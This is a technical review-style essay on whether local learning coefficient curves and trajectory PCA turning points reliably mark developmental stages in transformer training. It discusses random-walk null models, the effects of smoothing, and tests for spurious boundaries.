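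But ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and n isn't the number of training steps. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later generalises to new data. In their account, the LLC determines which solution is statistically preferable, but the optimiser's dynamics determine when the network moves to it. They found that LLC curves tracked the onset of generalisation. Test performance also showed this onset in their experiments, so the LLC wasn't the only evidence of the change.

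The shape of the curves also doesn't match the Bayesian argument, which predicts long plateaus and brief transitions. Hoogland and colleagues treat brief pauses as boundaries and the long rises and falls between them as stages. They cite earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), where sudden changes in the LLC accompanied rapid transitions in training. In larger models, they expect more gradual transitions with brief moments of stability in between. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the free-energy formula.

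The formula also accounts better for rises in the LLC than for falls. A network could lower its free energy by reducing its LLC at the same loss, so a fall doesn't contradict the theory. But Hoogland and colleagues say a full theoretical account of stages where the LLC falls remains an open problem.

### What the estimator does away from a minimum

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues admit in the preprint that their method goes beyond what its theoretical foundations justify. In the journal version, they report that the estimates were stable throughout training when the force pulling the sampler back toward the checkpoint was strong enough. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that does have a critical point at the checkpoint,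 but they leave the question open.

The simplest case away from a minimum is a loss with a constant gradient of length g. The sampler drifts downhill by nβg/γ on average, which lowers its average loss by nβg²/γ and makes the estimate −(nβ)²g²/γ. A slope therefore lowers the estimate and can make the total negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks that learn to satisfy physical equations, also interprets a negative estimate as a sign that the checkpoint wasn't a minimum. Strengthening the spring reduces the problem, but it also raises the curvature threshold γ/nβ, so the estimator misses more directions.

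With the language model's settings, a gradient of size g along directions with little curvature lowers the estimated LLC by 4.7g². The estimate could therefore rise as the gradient shrinks, or fall as it grows, with no change in degeneracy. A gradient of only 0.58 along such directions would be enough to produce a fall of 1.57, the size of one of the reported stages. Measuring the gradient at the same checkpoints would show whether this matters in practice.

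Since the theory doesn't cover these checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues justify the boundaries empirically, on the grounds that they roughly coincide with other changes in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, calls such evidence largely retrospective, because researchers detect the transitions and match them to known events only after training. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

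### The procedure and its results

Hoogland and colleagues use a Gaussian process to fit a flexible, smooth curve through the noisy LLC estimates from each checkpoint. They then calculate the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly later in training. They draw a boundary wherever the slope is exactly zero, and also wherever its size reaches a nonzero local minimum below a chosen tolerance. Without the local-minimum rule, several neighbouring checkpoints could all count as the same boundary.

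The preprint gives the following results for the language model (LM) and the regression model (LR). The last column follows from the sign of the LLC change before and after each boundary.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | LLC at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | near-plateau |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | maximum |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | minimum |
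| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | near-plateau |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | end of run |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | near-plateau |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | maximum |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | near-plateau |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | minimum |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | end of run |

Each model has four boundaries between its five stages. Two are turning points, where the LLC switches between rising and falling, and two are near-plateaus, where it slows down and then continues in the same direction. The slope at a turning point is exactly zero, so the procedure finds it at any tolerance. A near-plateau counts as a boundary only if the tolerance is high enough, so half of the eight boundaries depend on the tolerance.

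### How stable the boundaries are

In the preprint, Hoogland and colleagues relax the tolerance for the regression model. Four more candidate boundaries appear, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, and the five stages become nine. The researchers could name some change in behaviour or internal structure for each of the nine, so matching stages to changes doesn't tell us whether four boundaries or eight is the right number.

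Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run of the language model, and LR1 to LR5 in every run of the regression model. But LM5 split into further stages in three of the five language model runs. They say the LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and they draw no conclusions from the split. They also found no significant changes in the network during LM5.

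*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still uses the same five divisions and lists LM5 as a distinct stage whose main developments are undetermined.

LR5 is also less secure than its appearance in every run suggests. The LLC rises by 3.56 during this stage, while repeated estimates with different sampler seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. Smoothing over many checkpoints reduces this noise, and five runs are unlikely to show the same rise by chance. But the rise may not reflect a new stage of learning. The learning rate fell throughout this period, which may have contributed, and so may the way the LLC was estimated. The theory strictly requires a loss based on independent examples, whereas Hoogland and colleagues used one that counts overlapping parts of the same sequence. They compared the two versions at eight checkpoints, and the estimates were nearly identical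 except at the final one, where the version they used gave a higher value. LR5 ends at that checkpoint, so the choice of loss may account for some of its small rise. The comparison can't confirm this because it included no checkpoint near step 320,000, where the rise begins.

In the preprint's one-layer and two-layer language models, several changes in behaviour happen at step 900, but that step is a different kind of boundary in each. In the two-layer model, it is the first boundary, where the LLC pauses between two rises. In the one-layer model, it is the second boundary, at the end of a drop in the LLC that starts at step 400. The researchers didn't look closely into why the LLC drops.

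For the regression model, they also compared the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Both the curvature and the LLC rose at first during LR2, but the curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. During LR3, both fell until about step 120,000, when the curvature started to rise again.

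The journal version concludes that the Hessian misses three of the four boundaries and treats this as evidence that the LLC detects finer changes. That is possible, since the largest eigenvalues carry little information about degenerate directions, but it leaves most of the boundaries uncorroborated by a simpler measure of the same landscape. The preprint describes the curvature in the same words but counts only two missed boundaries, so deciding whether two features are close enough to match is partly a matter of judgement.

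### Two smooth rises and the pause between them

Smooth change can easily produce a near-plateau. Consider a group of N directions whose curvature grows as a power of the training step, a ∝ t^p, for the whole run. By the formula for the effect of the spring, this group contributes

(N/2) / (1 + e^(−(ln t − ln t₀)/s)), with s = 1/p,

to the LLC estimate. This is a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped rise, in log time. Its centre is at t₀, the step where the curvature reaches γ/nβ, and its width is s. The true LLC of the group is N/2 from beginning to end. Nothing happens to the network at t₀ except that its curvature passes a threshold set by the sampler.

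If we add a second group of the same size, whose curvature follows the same power law but is always k times smaller, that group reaches the threshold later, so the estimate rises twice. The centres of the two rises are ln k widths apart.

The slope of the combined curve is the sum of two bumps, one for each rise. The slope dips halfway between them only if both bumps are curving upwards there. A logistic bump begins to curve upwards ln(2 + √3) = 1.317 widths from its centre, so a dip appears once the centres are more than 2.63s apart, which here means k is above about 14. The table shows how deep the dip is. In the third column, s = 0.5, so each rise goes from 10% to 90% of its height while the step number grows ninefold.

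| Distance between centres | Curvature ratio k | Ratio of steps between centres, if s = 0.5 | Slope in the dip, as a share of the peak slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 7 | 2.7 | no dip |
| 3s | 20 | 4.5 | 98% |
| 4s | 55 | 7.4 | 78% |
| 6s | 403 | 20 | 36% |
| 8s | 2,981 | 55 | 14% |
| 10s | 22,026 | 148 | 5% |

The procedure draws a boundary only if the slope in the dip is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10% of the peak slope, it would divide only the last of these curves into two stages. With a tolerance of 40%, it would also divide the two above it. Every curve follows the same power law from start to finish, so each of these boundaries would be spurious.

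Two rises 10s apart may not deserve to be called separate stages on their spacing alone. Each rise takes 4.4s to go from 10% to 90% of its height, which leaves 5.6s between the end of one and the start of the next. In log time, the quiet period is therefore only about 1.3 times as long as the period of fast change. When the rises are 6s apart, it is about a third as long as the period of fast change.

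Using one fixed tolerance for the whole run also makes the procedure more likely to find near-plateaus in parts of the run where the LLC changes little. If two rises of 25 each are 6s apart, with s = 0.5, the slope between them falls to 4.5 per unit of log time. If the rises are 5 each, it falls to 0.9. A tolerance of 2 would put a boundary between the small rises but not between the large ones, although the two curves have the same shape.

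This calculation shows that a near-plateau alone isn't enough to distinguish a transition from two overlapping smooth changes, so the boundaries at the ends of LM1, LM4, LR1 and LR3 are uncertain. A pause may well mark a real transition, though. Real losses aren't sums of separate quadratic directions, and the calculation doesn't show that curvature grew in this way in the two transformers.

### Why turning points are stronger evidence

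The sum of two rising curves always rises, so two rising components can't produce a maximum or a minimum. When the LLC estimate turns from rising to falling, either something is lowering it or the turn is noise. The turning points at the ends of LM2, LM3, LR2 and LR4 are therefore harder to dismiss than the near-plateaus.

The clearest turning point is the maximum at the end of LR2. The LLC rises by 149 before it and falls by a total of 56 over the next two stages, far more than the sampler noise. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may partly reflect many weights shrinking to zero. The turning points around LM3 involve a much smaller fall of 1.57. Since LM3 appeared in all five runs, chance is unlikely to explain it, but a systematic effect such as a change in the gradient still could.

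However, a turning point doesn't require an abrupt event. Suppose that the LLC estimate contains one smooth logistic rise and one smooth logistic fall, both of width s, with the fall centred 4s after the rise. The curve has a maximum as long as the height of the fall is more than e^(−4), or about 2%, of the height of the rise. The maximum occurs where the two rates of change cancel out, which need not be a special point in either process.

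The date of the maximum also depends on the relative size of the rise and the fall. If the fall is half as high as the rise, the maximum comes about 2.5s after the centre of the rise. If the fall is a twentieth as high, it comes at 4.4s. With s = 0.5, the smaller fall puts the boundary at a step about 2.6 times as late, even though the timing of both processes is unchanged. A turning point can show that some opposing change has become dominant, but not when that change began.

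### Do the estimates themselves hold up?

The analysis above takes the LLC curve as given, but the curve's shape depends on the sampler. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* warns that LLC estimates may be systematically biased and that they vary with the inverse temperature β. In its experiments, the only theoretically justified value of β makes estimation unstable. The paper therefore keeps the settings fixed and compares checkpoints of a single model, under the hypothesis that the bias doesn't distort such comparisons. Fixed settings may not be enough, because they also fix the curvature threshold, and the estimate will change if directions cross that threshold during training.

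Researchers choose the sampler settings partly by looking for stable estimates. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes trying a grid of settings on a few runs and checkpoints and selecting a range where the estimate doesn't depend on the step size. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't establish that the estimate equals the true LLC.

The study's final settings were nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, whereas Hoogland and colleagues had earlier used nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3 for their own regression transformer. By the formula for quadratic directions, the curvature threshold is about 600 times lower in the later study. The two sets of LLC values are therefore not on the same scale, and a plateau in one might not appear in the other.

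Hoogland and colleagues also found that settings that work at the end of training can produce diverging estimates earlier, so they checked their settings on a selection of earlier checkpoints.

The choice of sampler also affects the estimate. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with known coefficients and found that adaptive ones, which adjust their step size for each parameter, gave more accurate estimates. Hoogland and colleagues used the standard, non-adaptive version. Estimating the coefficient accurately is easier in a linear network at a known solution than in a transformer halfway through training.

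Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, addresses checkpoints that aren't at a minimum. The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, but it isn't clear what to subtract when the network is still moving. Cai instead uses the variance of the sampler's loss, which needs no baseline. In the idealised case, the excess loss has a variance of λ/(nβ)², so λ can be calculated from the variance as well as from the mean. But evaluating the loss on small batches of data adds noise, which inflates the variance. Cai measures this noise by repeating the evaluation at the same parameters, and subtracts it.

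The correction changed the shape of the variance curve in all five of the small networks that Cai trained to recognise handwritten digits. The corrected variance reached a trough mid-training and then rose again, while the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100. The trough and later rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and spring strength. A method that looks for turning points would put a boundary at the trough in the corrected curve, but the uncorrected curve doesn't show the later rise.

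## Do turning points in a principal component analysis of model outputs mark events in training?

The learning coefficient describes one checkpoint at a time, while trajectory PCA compares the outputs of all the checkpoints in a run. A step can therefore look like a turning point in one selection of checkpoints and not in another. Hoogland and colleagues took the method from molecular dynamics, where researchers use it to study how molecules move. In their 2024 preprint, they call it by that field's name, essential dynamics.

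### From outputs to a curve

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, each checkpoint makes 16 predictions on each of 512 fixed input sequences, which gives 8,192 numbers. A table holds these numbers, with one row for each of the T checkpoints. Each row is a point in 8,192-dimensional space, and the training run is a path through that space.

Next, the researchers subtract each column's average over the run. PCA then finds the direction in which the points vary most (component 1), the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation (component 2), and so on. A checkpoint's score on a component is its position along that direction. A turn in a plot of two or three of these scores is a step where one score stops rising and begins to fall, or the reverse.

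PCA makes turns almost unavoidable because the scores on different components must be uncorrelated over the run. Component 1 often moves in one direction throughout, since a network in training moves away from where it started. Component 2 must then reverse at least once, whatever happened in training, because if it only rose or only fell, its scores would be correlated with those of component 1. The existence of a turn is therefore not evidence of an event, although its position might be.

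### Where a random walk turns

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out where the turning points fall when there are no events. Their null model is a random walk, in which each position equals the previous one plus a random displacement with a mean of zero. They prove their result by approximating large matrices, but there is a shorter proof.

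In a space with very many dimensions, independent random displacements are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so the inner product of two positions comes almost entirely from the displacements they share. The positions at steps s and t share their first min(s, t) displacements. If the displacements are scaled so that their average squared length is 1, the inner product is about min(s, t). PCA needs only these inner products to calculate the scores.

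For a long walk of length T, we can treat time as continuous. The scores on a component then form a curve f(t) that averages to zero and satisfies

∫₀ᵀ min(s, t) f(s) ds = λ f(t) + c,

where λ is proportional to the component's variance and the constant c comes from subtracting the average. Differentiating once gives

∫ₜᵀ f(s) ds = λ f′(t).

The left side is zero at t = T, where the integral covers nothing, and at t = 0, because f averages to zero. The curve must therefore be flat at both ends. Differentiating again gives −f = λf″, which only sines and cosines satisfy. The ones that are flat at both ends are

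f(t) = cos(kπt/T), with λ = T²/(k²π²),

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Component 1 moves from one extreme to the other without turning. Component 2 turns at T/2, and component 3 turns at T/3 and 2T/3. None of these turns marks an event, since every displacement comes from the same distribution. Plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and the parabola turns at T/2. Plotting component 3 against component 2 gives a loop. Both figures are Lissajous curves, which come from plotting two sinusoids of different frequency against each other.

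Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the result holds for any distribution of displacements with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as the displacements occupy many more dimensions than there are steps. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the cosines. Momentum, which makes each displacement partly repeat the one before, doesn't change the result for long walks.

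Training also has a direction, because the optimiser keeps lowering the loss. If a random walk drifts steadily in one direction, component 1 captures the drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that the remaining components then behave as they would without the drift. Their scores must be uncorrelated with it, but this hardly moves the turning points. When the drift is strong, component 2 still turns at T/2, and component 3 turns at 0.325T and 0.675T.

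A pull towards a minimum makes more difference. Suppose each step also moves the walk a fraction α of the way back to the minimum. When α is small, a walk that starts at the minimum behaves like an ordinary random walk for roughly 1/(2α) steps, then wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of an ordinary random walk, while the curves for α = 0.1 looked nothing like them. The false turns are therefore most likely before a network settles near a minimum, which is also when researchers look for stages.

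### How closely real training resembles a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this null model with two real training runs, applying PCA to the parameters instead of the outputs. In one run, they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. They projected its parameters onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible. The variance of the components resembled that of a random walk with a large drift. Component 1 had more variance than it would in a random walk without drift, especially late in training, and the other components roughly followed the random-walk pattern. The plotted curves from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk.

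The other network was a linear image classifier trained for 10,000 steps. Its trajectory looked most like a random walk early in training. By the end, noise dominated the higher components, as it would in a walk that had settled around a minimum.

The researchers also ran PCA separately on 1,500 consecutive steps, or 1% of the run, from the beginning, middle and end of ResNet-50's training. The random-walk shapes appeared in these short windows too, although the resemblance weakened late in training. An event is very unlikely to have fallen halfway through each window, so the turns more likely come from the method than from events in training.

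This evidence is less direct for outputs than for parameters. The derivation applies to outputs if the changes in separate periods of training are nearly at right angles. That is plausible for noise, but a network learning one skill may change its answers to thousands of inputs in a coordinated way.

### False turns in smooth data

Non-random processes can also produce these shapes. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) showed that smoothness over time, or small shifts in timing, can create oscillations in the scores even when nothing in the data oscillates. When the data are smooth but not an exact random walk, the scores can be stretched or squeezed versions of the cosines. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that methods like PCA optimise a specific statistical feature of the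 data, which needn't match the most intuitive explanation.

Neuroscientists have met the problem of time shifts when they combine recordings of neurons. Suppose that all the neurons follow the same signal z(t), but neuron i has strength aᵢ and runs ahead by a small time τᵢ. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) expands this as

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

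When data consist of copies of one signal shifted in time, PCA finds one component that resembles the signal and another that resembles its rate of change. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) simulated neurons with identical bell-shaped responses and random time offsets. The plot of component 2 against component 1 was shaped like a horseshoe.

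The same could happen in training. A network might learn one skill along a smooth S-shaped curve, with its answers to some inputs improving slightly earlier than its answers to others. If its progress z follows a logistic curve of width s, the rate of change is z(1 − z)/s. Plotting this rate against z gives a parabola that turns when learning is half complete. The turn is a real feature of the curve, because it marks where learning is fastest, but it doesn't separate two stages, because the network is learning the same skill before and after it.

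### What the variance shares can show

The random-walk result also predicts that component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the total variance, which is 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. Hoogland and colleagues report 56%, 15% and 7% for their language model, and 65%, 8% and 5% for their regression model. The table adds two calculated cases for comparison.

| Path | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
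|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, evenly spaced checkpoints | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Random walk of 50,000 steps, logarithmically spaced checkpoints | 66% | 14% | 6% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |
| Two equal straight legs at right angles | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The language model's numbers are so close to those of the evenly spaced random walk that someone who saw only these numbers couldn't tell the trained network from a process with no events. Component 1's high share of the variance also doesn't show that training is simple or orderly, since a random walk in thousands of dimensions has a high share too.

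The match doesn't prove that the network was moving at random. The path in the last row has a clear event, a right-angle turn halfway through the run, and is straight before and after it. For both this path and the random walk, component 1 explains exactly four times as much variance as component 2. In the language model, the ratio is 3.7. Adding noise in many other directions would lower both shares and leave the ratio about the same, so a path with a real corner could come close to the language model's figures for these two components. The variance shares depend on how far a path spreads in each direction, but not on the order in which it passes through its points.

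The regression model fits less well, because component 2 explains only an eighth as much variance as component 1. A strong drift would raise component 1's share of the variance in this way. The regression model's checkpoints were also unevenly spaced, which changes the null model, as the second row shows. Spacing affects when turns are expected even more than it affects the shares. For a random walk of 50,000 steps, component 2 turns at step 25,000 if the checkpoints are evenly spaced and at about step 11,200 if they are logarithmically spaced.

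### The preprint's answer to the random-walk problem

In their preprint, Hoogland and colleagues treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis for trajectory PCA and accept that a turn at some step is not sufficient evidence of an important event there. To compare their networks with the null, they simulated Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time) with 5,000 time steps in 10,000 dimensions, and plotted its first four principal components over time next to those of the language and regression models.

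They found that many of the networks' components resembled the sinusoids only during certain stages of training. They conclude that dismissing a plot because it looks like a Lissajous curve would be too conservative, since one part of training might resemble a random walk and dominate the plot while the rest contains real structure. Plotting each component against time is therefore a better check than looking only at the curves.

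But a random walk that slows down should also produce a partial resemblance. If its steps shrink over time, the scores follow distorted cosines at first and then level off. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the curves for their two networks over all of training resembled those of a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps. They also trained a separate linear model on artificial data, measured how fast its steps shrank, and simulated a random walk with the same rate of decay, whose curves looked very similar to the model's. Brownian motion that never slows down is therefore too simple a null model for a whole training run.

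Slowing down also changes where the turns fall. In the language model, component 2 turns near step 7,000, far from the halfway point at step 25,000. This does not by itself rule out the null model, because a random walk of 50,000 steps would also turn near step 7,000 if its expected squared displacement halved about every 3,200 steps. The language model had a constant learning rate, so its outputs may not have slowed down that much. Measuring how far the outputs moved between checkpoints would show whether they did.

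The preprint also treats turns as meaningful only at what it calls forms, where the curve turns in all the component plots at once.

### Turns that agree with other evidence

The argument that some turning points are discovered rather than imposed starts with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied how induction heads form in 34 transformers and whether they account for in-context learning. An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th.

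Their version of trajectory PCA used losses instead of raw outputs. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and ran PCA on the checkpoints of several models together. Every model's path except the one-layer model's changed direction during an early window of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. The one-layer model can't form induction heads because they depend on two attention heads in different layers.

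The one-layer model is a negative control. If PCA alone had created the pivot, the one-layer model should have pivoted too. Other evidence for the event doesn't depend on PCA. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss had a bump there. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. These results are strong evidence of an event in small models, but the researchers describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

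Running PCA on several models together can avoid the false turn that a single random walk produces. If M models start from the same point and then follow independent random walks, PCA first separates the models from one another, and none of the first M − 1 components turns. But models that learn from similar text don't move independently. If most of them follow a similar path, that path largely determines the shared components. A model that learns differently may then show no turn along those components simply because they mostly reflect the other models' path.

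A separate PCA of the one-layer model would help by showing whether its component 2 turns at the same step as the others. A turn alone would tell us little, because component 2 would have to reverse somewhere if component 1 didn't. The sharpness of the turn is also a poor guide, because Hoogland and colleagues found that an apparently sharp point in these plots became a rounded bend when they used more frequent checkpoints.

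*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studied transformers trained on in-context linear regression, as Hoogland and colleagues had, but varied the number of different relationships, or tasks, in the training data. A model trained on few tasks can memorise them, while one trained on many learns ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, some models first approach ridge regression and later switch to memorisation. In a PCA of all the models together, the paths of these models bent towards ridge regression before turning away.

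They warn that turning points in principal component plots don't necessarily reflect a meaningful signal, and say they trust theirs only because it agrees with the out-of-distribution loss, which is the loss on tasks from outside the training set. That loss fell while the models approached ridge regression, reached its minimum when component 2 turned, and rose again as the models memorised.

An artefact is less likely in this experiment because the researchers calculated the outputs that perfect ridge regression and perfect memorisation would give, and plotted both without including them in the PCA. With these reference points, a reader can see what a model is turning away from as well as when it turns.

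The timing also changes with the training data. The out-of-distribution loss reached its minimum at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 tasks and step 14,700 with 128 tasks. All the runs lasted 150,000 steps and used the same checkpoints, so if run length had determined the turns, they would have come at about the same step in every model. Models with very few tasks went straight to memorisation, and those with 362 or more stayed with ridge regression, so the detour appeared only in the range where the out-of-distribution loss first fell and then rose.

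The turn alone would be much weaker evidence. The two plotted components explain only 27.5% of the variance, and the researchers got fairly different results when they used only evenly spaced checkpoints. They accept that the shapes in their plots are distorted Lissajous curves, but argue that the information lies in the differences between models.

### Cutting the run short

The derivation suggests a test for a single run. The researcher removes the later checkpoints, recomputes the PCA on the rest and sees where the turn falls. In an ordinary random walk, component 2 always turns halfway through the data, so halving the run halves the step at which it turns. A turn that reflects an event should stay at the same step as long as the shortened run includes the event.

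The path with a right-angle corner shows why. Let x be the distance along the first leg and y the distance along the second. Neither decreases, so they are positively correlated over the run. Component 1 therefore combines them with weights of the same sign, and component 2 with weights of opposite signs. The score on component 2 rises along one leg and falls along the other, so it turns exactly at the corner, however long the second leg is.

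The table shows the step at which component 2 would turn in three processes with evenly spaced checkpoints. In the shrinking walk, the expected squared displacement halves about every 2,170 steps.

| Last step included | Ordinary random walk | Random walk with shrinking steps | Path with a corner at step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| 25,000 | 12,500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
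| 12,500 | 6,250 | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| 6,250 | 3,125 | 2,400 | 5,000 |

The test easily separates the ordinary random walk from the path with a corner, but the shrinking walk is harder to tell apart from that path. Cutting the shrinking walk's run in half moves its turn by only 8%, because the walk has almost stopped by then and the discarded checkpoints are nearly identical. Someone who made only that cut might conclude that the turn marks an event at about step 4,900. The shrinking walk becomes clearly distinguishable from the path with a corner only after cuts that remove part of the period when the walk was still moving.

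A better comparison is with simulated random walks that have the same step sizes as the network. The researcher measures how far the outputs move between neighbouring checkpoints, simulates many walks that move by those amounts in random directions, and cuts them at the same places. Turns in the simulated walks also stay in place once the steps become small, so if the network's turn moves about as much as they do, the test hasn't found evidence of an event. If the network's turn stays in place through cuts that clearly move the simulated ones, that is one kind of evidence for an event.

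The researcher has to repeat the PCA after every cut. Keeping the original components and only deleting the later points leaves the rest of the curve unchanged, so every turn passes the test. Components can also change order when the run gets shorter, so that component 2 of the short run resembles component 3 of the full one. The researcher should therefore match components by direction rather than by number. The cut also has to leave enough training after the suspected event for the new direction to show up above the noise.

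Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein came close to this test when they analyzed separate windows of ResNet-50's training, and the random-walk shapes moved with the window. A turn that stayed near the same step would be harder to interpret, because a single skill that the network learns smoothly, with slightly different timing on different inputs, would also produce one if the shortened run still included the skill's whole rise. The test can show that the length of the run didn't create a turn, but a researcher needs measurements of what the network can do, such as the out-of-distribution loss, to find out whether one kind of learning replaced another.

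## How do smoothing, checkpoint spacing and the time axis move the boundaries?

Researchers choose which checkpoints to measure, how heavily to smooth the measurements, and whether to measure time in steps or in the logarithm of steps before they apply a segmentation method. Each choice can add, remove or move boundaries, and a short calculation often shows by how much.

### Why a raw curve has no usable slope

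The plateau method needs the slope of the LLC curve, which can be estimated by subtracting each LLC estimate from the next and dividing by the time between them. As checkpoints get closer together, the real change between them shrinks relative to the noise, which stays the same size.

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.2 between LLC estimates with different sampler seeds. The LLC falls by 44.1 during stage LR4, or about 1.2 between neighbouring checkpoints near step 200,000. If the noise in each estimate is independent, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard deviation of 5.9 and would show a rise instead of a fall 42% of the time.

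Gaussian smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. A value at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2w²), where w is the smoothing width, so values more than about 2w away have little effect.

A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about the curve, usually that values close together in time are similar and that the similarity fades over a chosen length scale. It computes the average of all such curves, weighted by how well they fit the data. The result is also a weighted average of the measurements, but the weights depend on the noise, the number of checkpoints and the length scale. For example, with a length scale of 0.5 decades (a decade is a tenfold increase in steps), a typical amplitude of 20, noise of 2 and 100 checkpoints per decade, a Gaussian process leaves about as many wiggles in pure noise as a Gaussian kernel of width 0.19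 decades. With ten times as many checkpoints, the equivalent width falls to 0.17 decades.

### How many turning points noise produces

Suppose that the true curve is flat and the measurements are independent noise. The middle one of any three neighbouring values is equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or in between, so two thirds of the checkpoints are local maxima or minima. Smoothing removes most of these extrema, and a formula that the engineer Stephen Rice derived in the 1940s gives the number that remain. A smooth random curve with a mean of zero and normally distributed values crosses zero at an average rate of

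(1/π) × (standard deviation of its slope) / (standard deviation of its values).

Extrema occur where the slope is zero, so their rate is 1/π times the ratio of the second derivative's standard deviation to the slope's. For independent noise smoothed with a Gaussian kernel, this ratio is √(3/2)/w, so the smoothed noise has about 0.39/w extrema per unit of time, whatever the size of the noise.

The language model's analysed checkpoints run from about step 100 to step 50,000, or 2.7 decades. Over that span, flat noise has 10 or 11 extrema at w = 0.1 decades and 3 or 4 at w = 0.3. Applying the formula one derivative higher adds 0.057/w near-plateaus per decade, where the slope has a nonzero local minimum in magnitude. A tolerance generous enough to count these would give about 12 boundaries at w = 0.1 and 4 at w = 0.3. Four boundaries were also reported for each transformer, but the match means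 little because a different w would give a different number.

Real LLC curves aren't flat, and a steep trend hides the extrema. If the true curve rises at a rate m, the slope reaches zero only where the noise slopes downwards at the same rate. This multiplies the expected number of extrema by exp(−m²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation of the smoothed noise's slope:

s = σ √(δ / (4√π w³)),

with σ the noise in each estimate and δ the distance between checkpoints. When the trend is as steep as s, 61% of the extrema remain. At twice s, 14% remain, and at three times s, about 1%. The table gives the expected number over 2.7 decades with 100 checkpoints per decade and σ = 2.

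| Smoothing width, in decades | No trend | Rise of 1 per decade | Rise of 5 per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 2.6 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 | less than 0.001 |

Widening the kernel helps much more when the curve has a trend, because s shrinks as w^(−3/2), but no width in the table is safe where the curve really is nearly flat.

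The language model's LLC rises by an average of 26 per decade in stage LM2 and 29 in LM4, but only 3.8 in LM5. Noise with σ = 2 would create about 0.05 false extrema in LM2 and 0.5 in LM5, given a kernel of 0.06 decades and the actual checkpoint spacing. On a rising curve, false extrema come in pairs, a maximum followed by a minimum, so roughly a quarter of runs would show an extra pair in LM5. In the study, LM5 split in three of the five runs. Noise with σ above 2 late in training could explain this, and Hoogland and colleagues used fewer sampling chains for the additional language model runs, which makes those estimates noisier.

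### Averaging makes waves, but widening the kernel doesn't add any

In the 1920s, the economist Eugen Slutsky and the statistician Udny Yule showed that averaging or summing random numbers can produce series that look like regular waves. Slutsky summed random lottery digits ten at a time, and the result resembled a record of business cycles. Their finding seems to conflict with a theorem that widening a Gaussian kernel never increases the number of extrema in a one-dimensional curve smoothed with it.

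Raw noise has far more extrema than the smoothed series. It reverses direction every one or two checkpoints, so it doesn't look like a set of stages. Smoothing removes most of these reversals and leaves slow waves, in which many consecutive checkpoints appear to move in the same direction. These waves were already in the noise, but faster fluctuations hid them.

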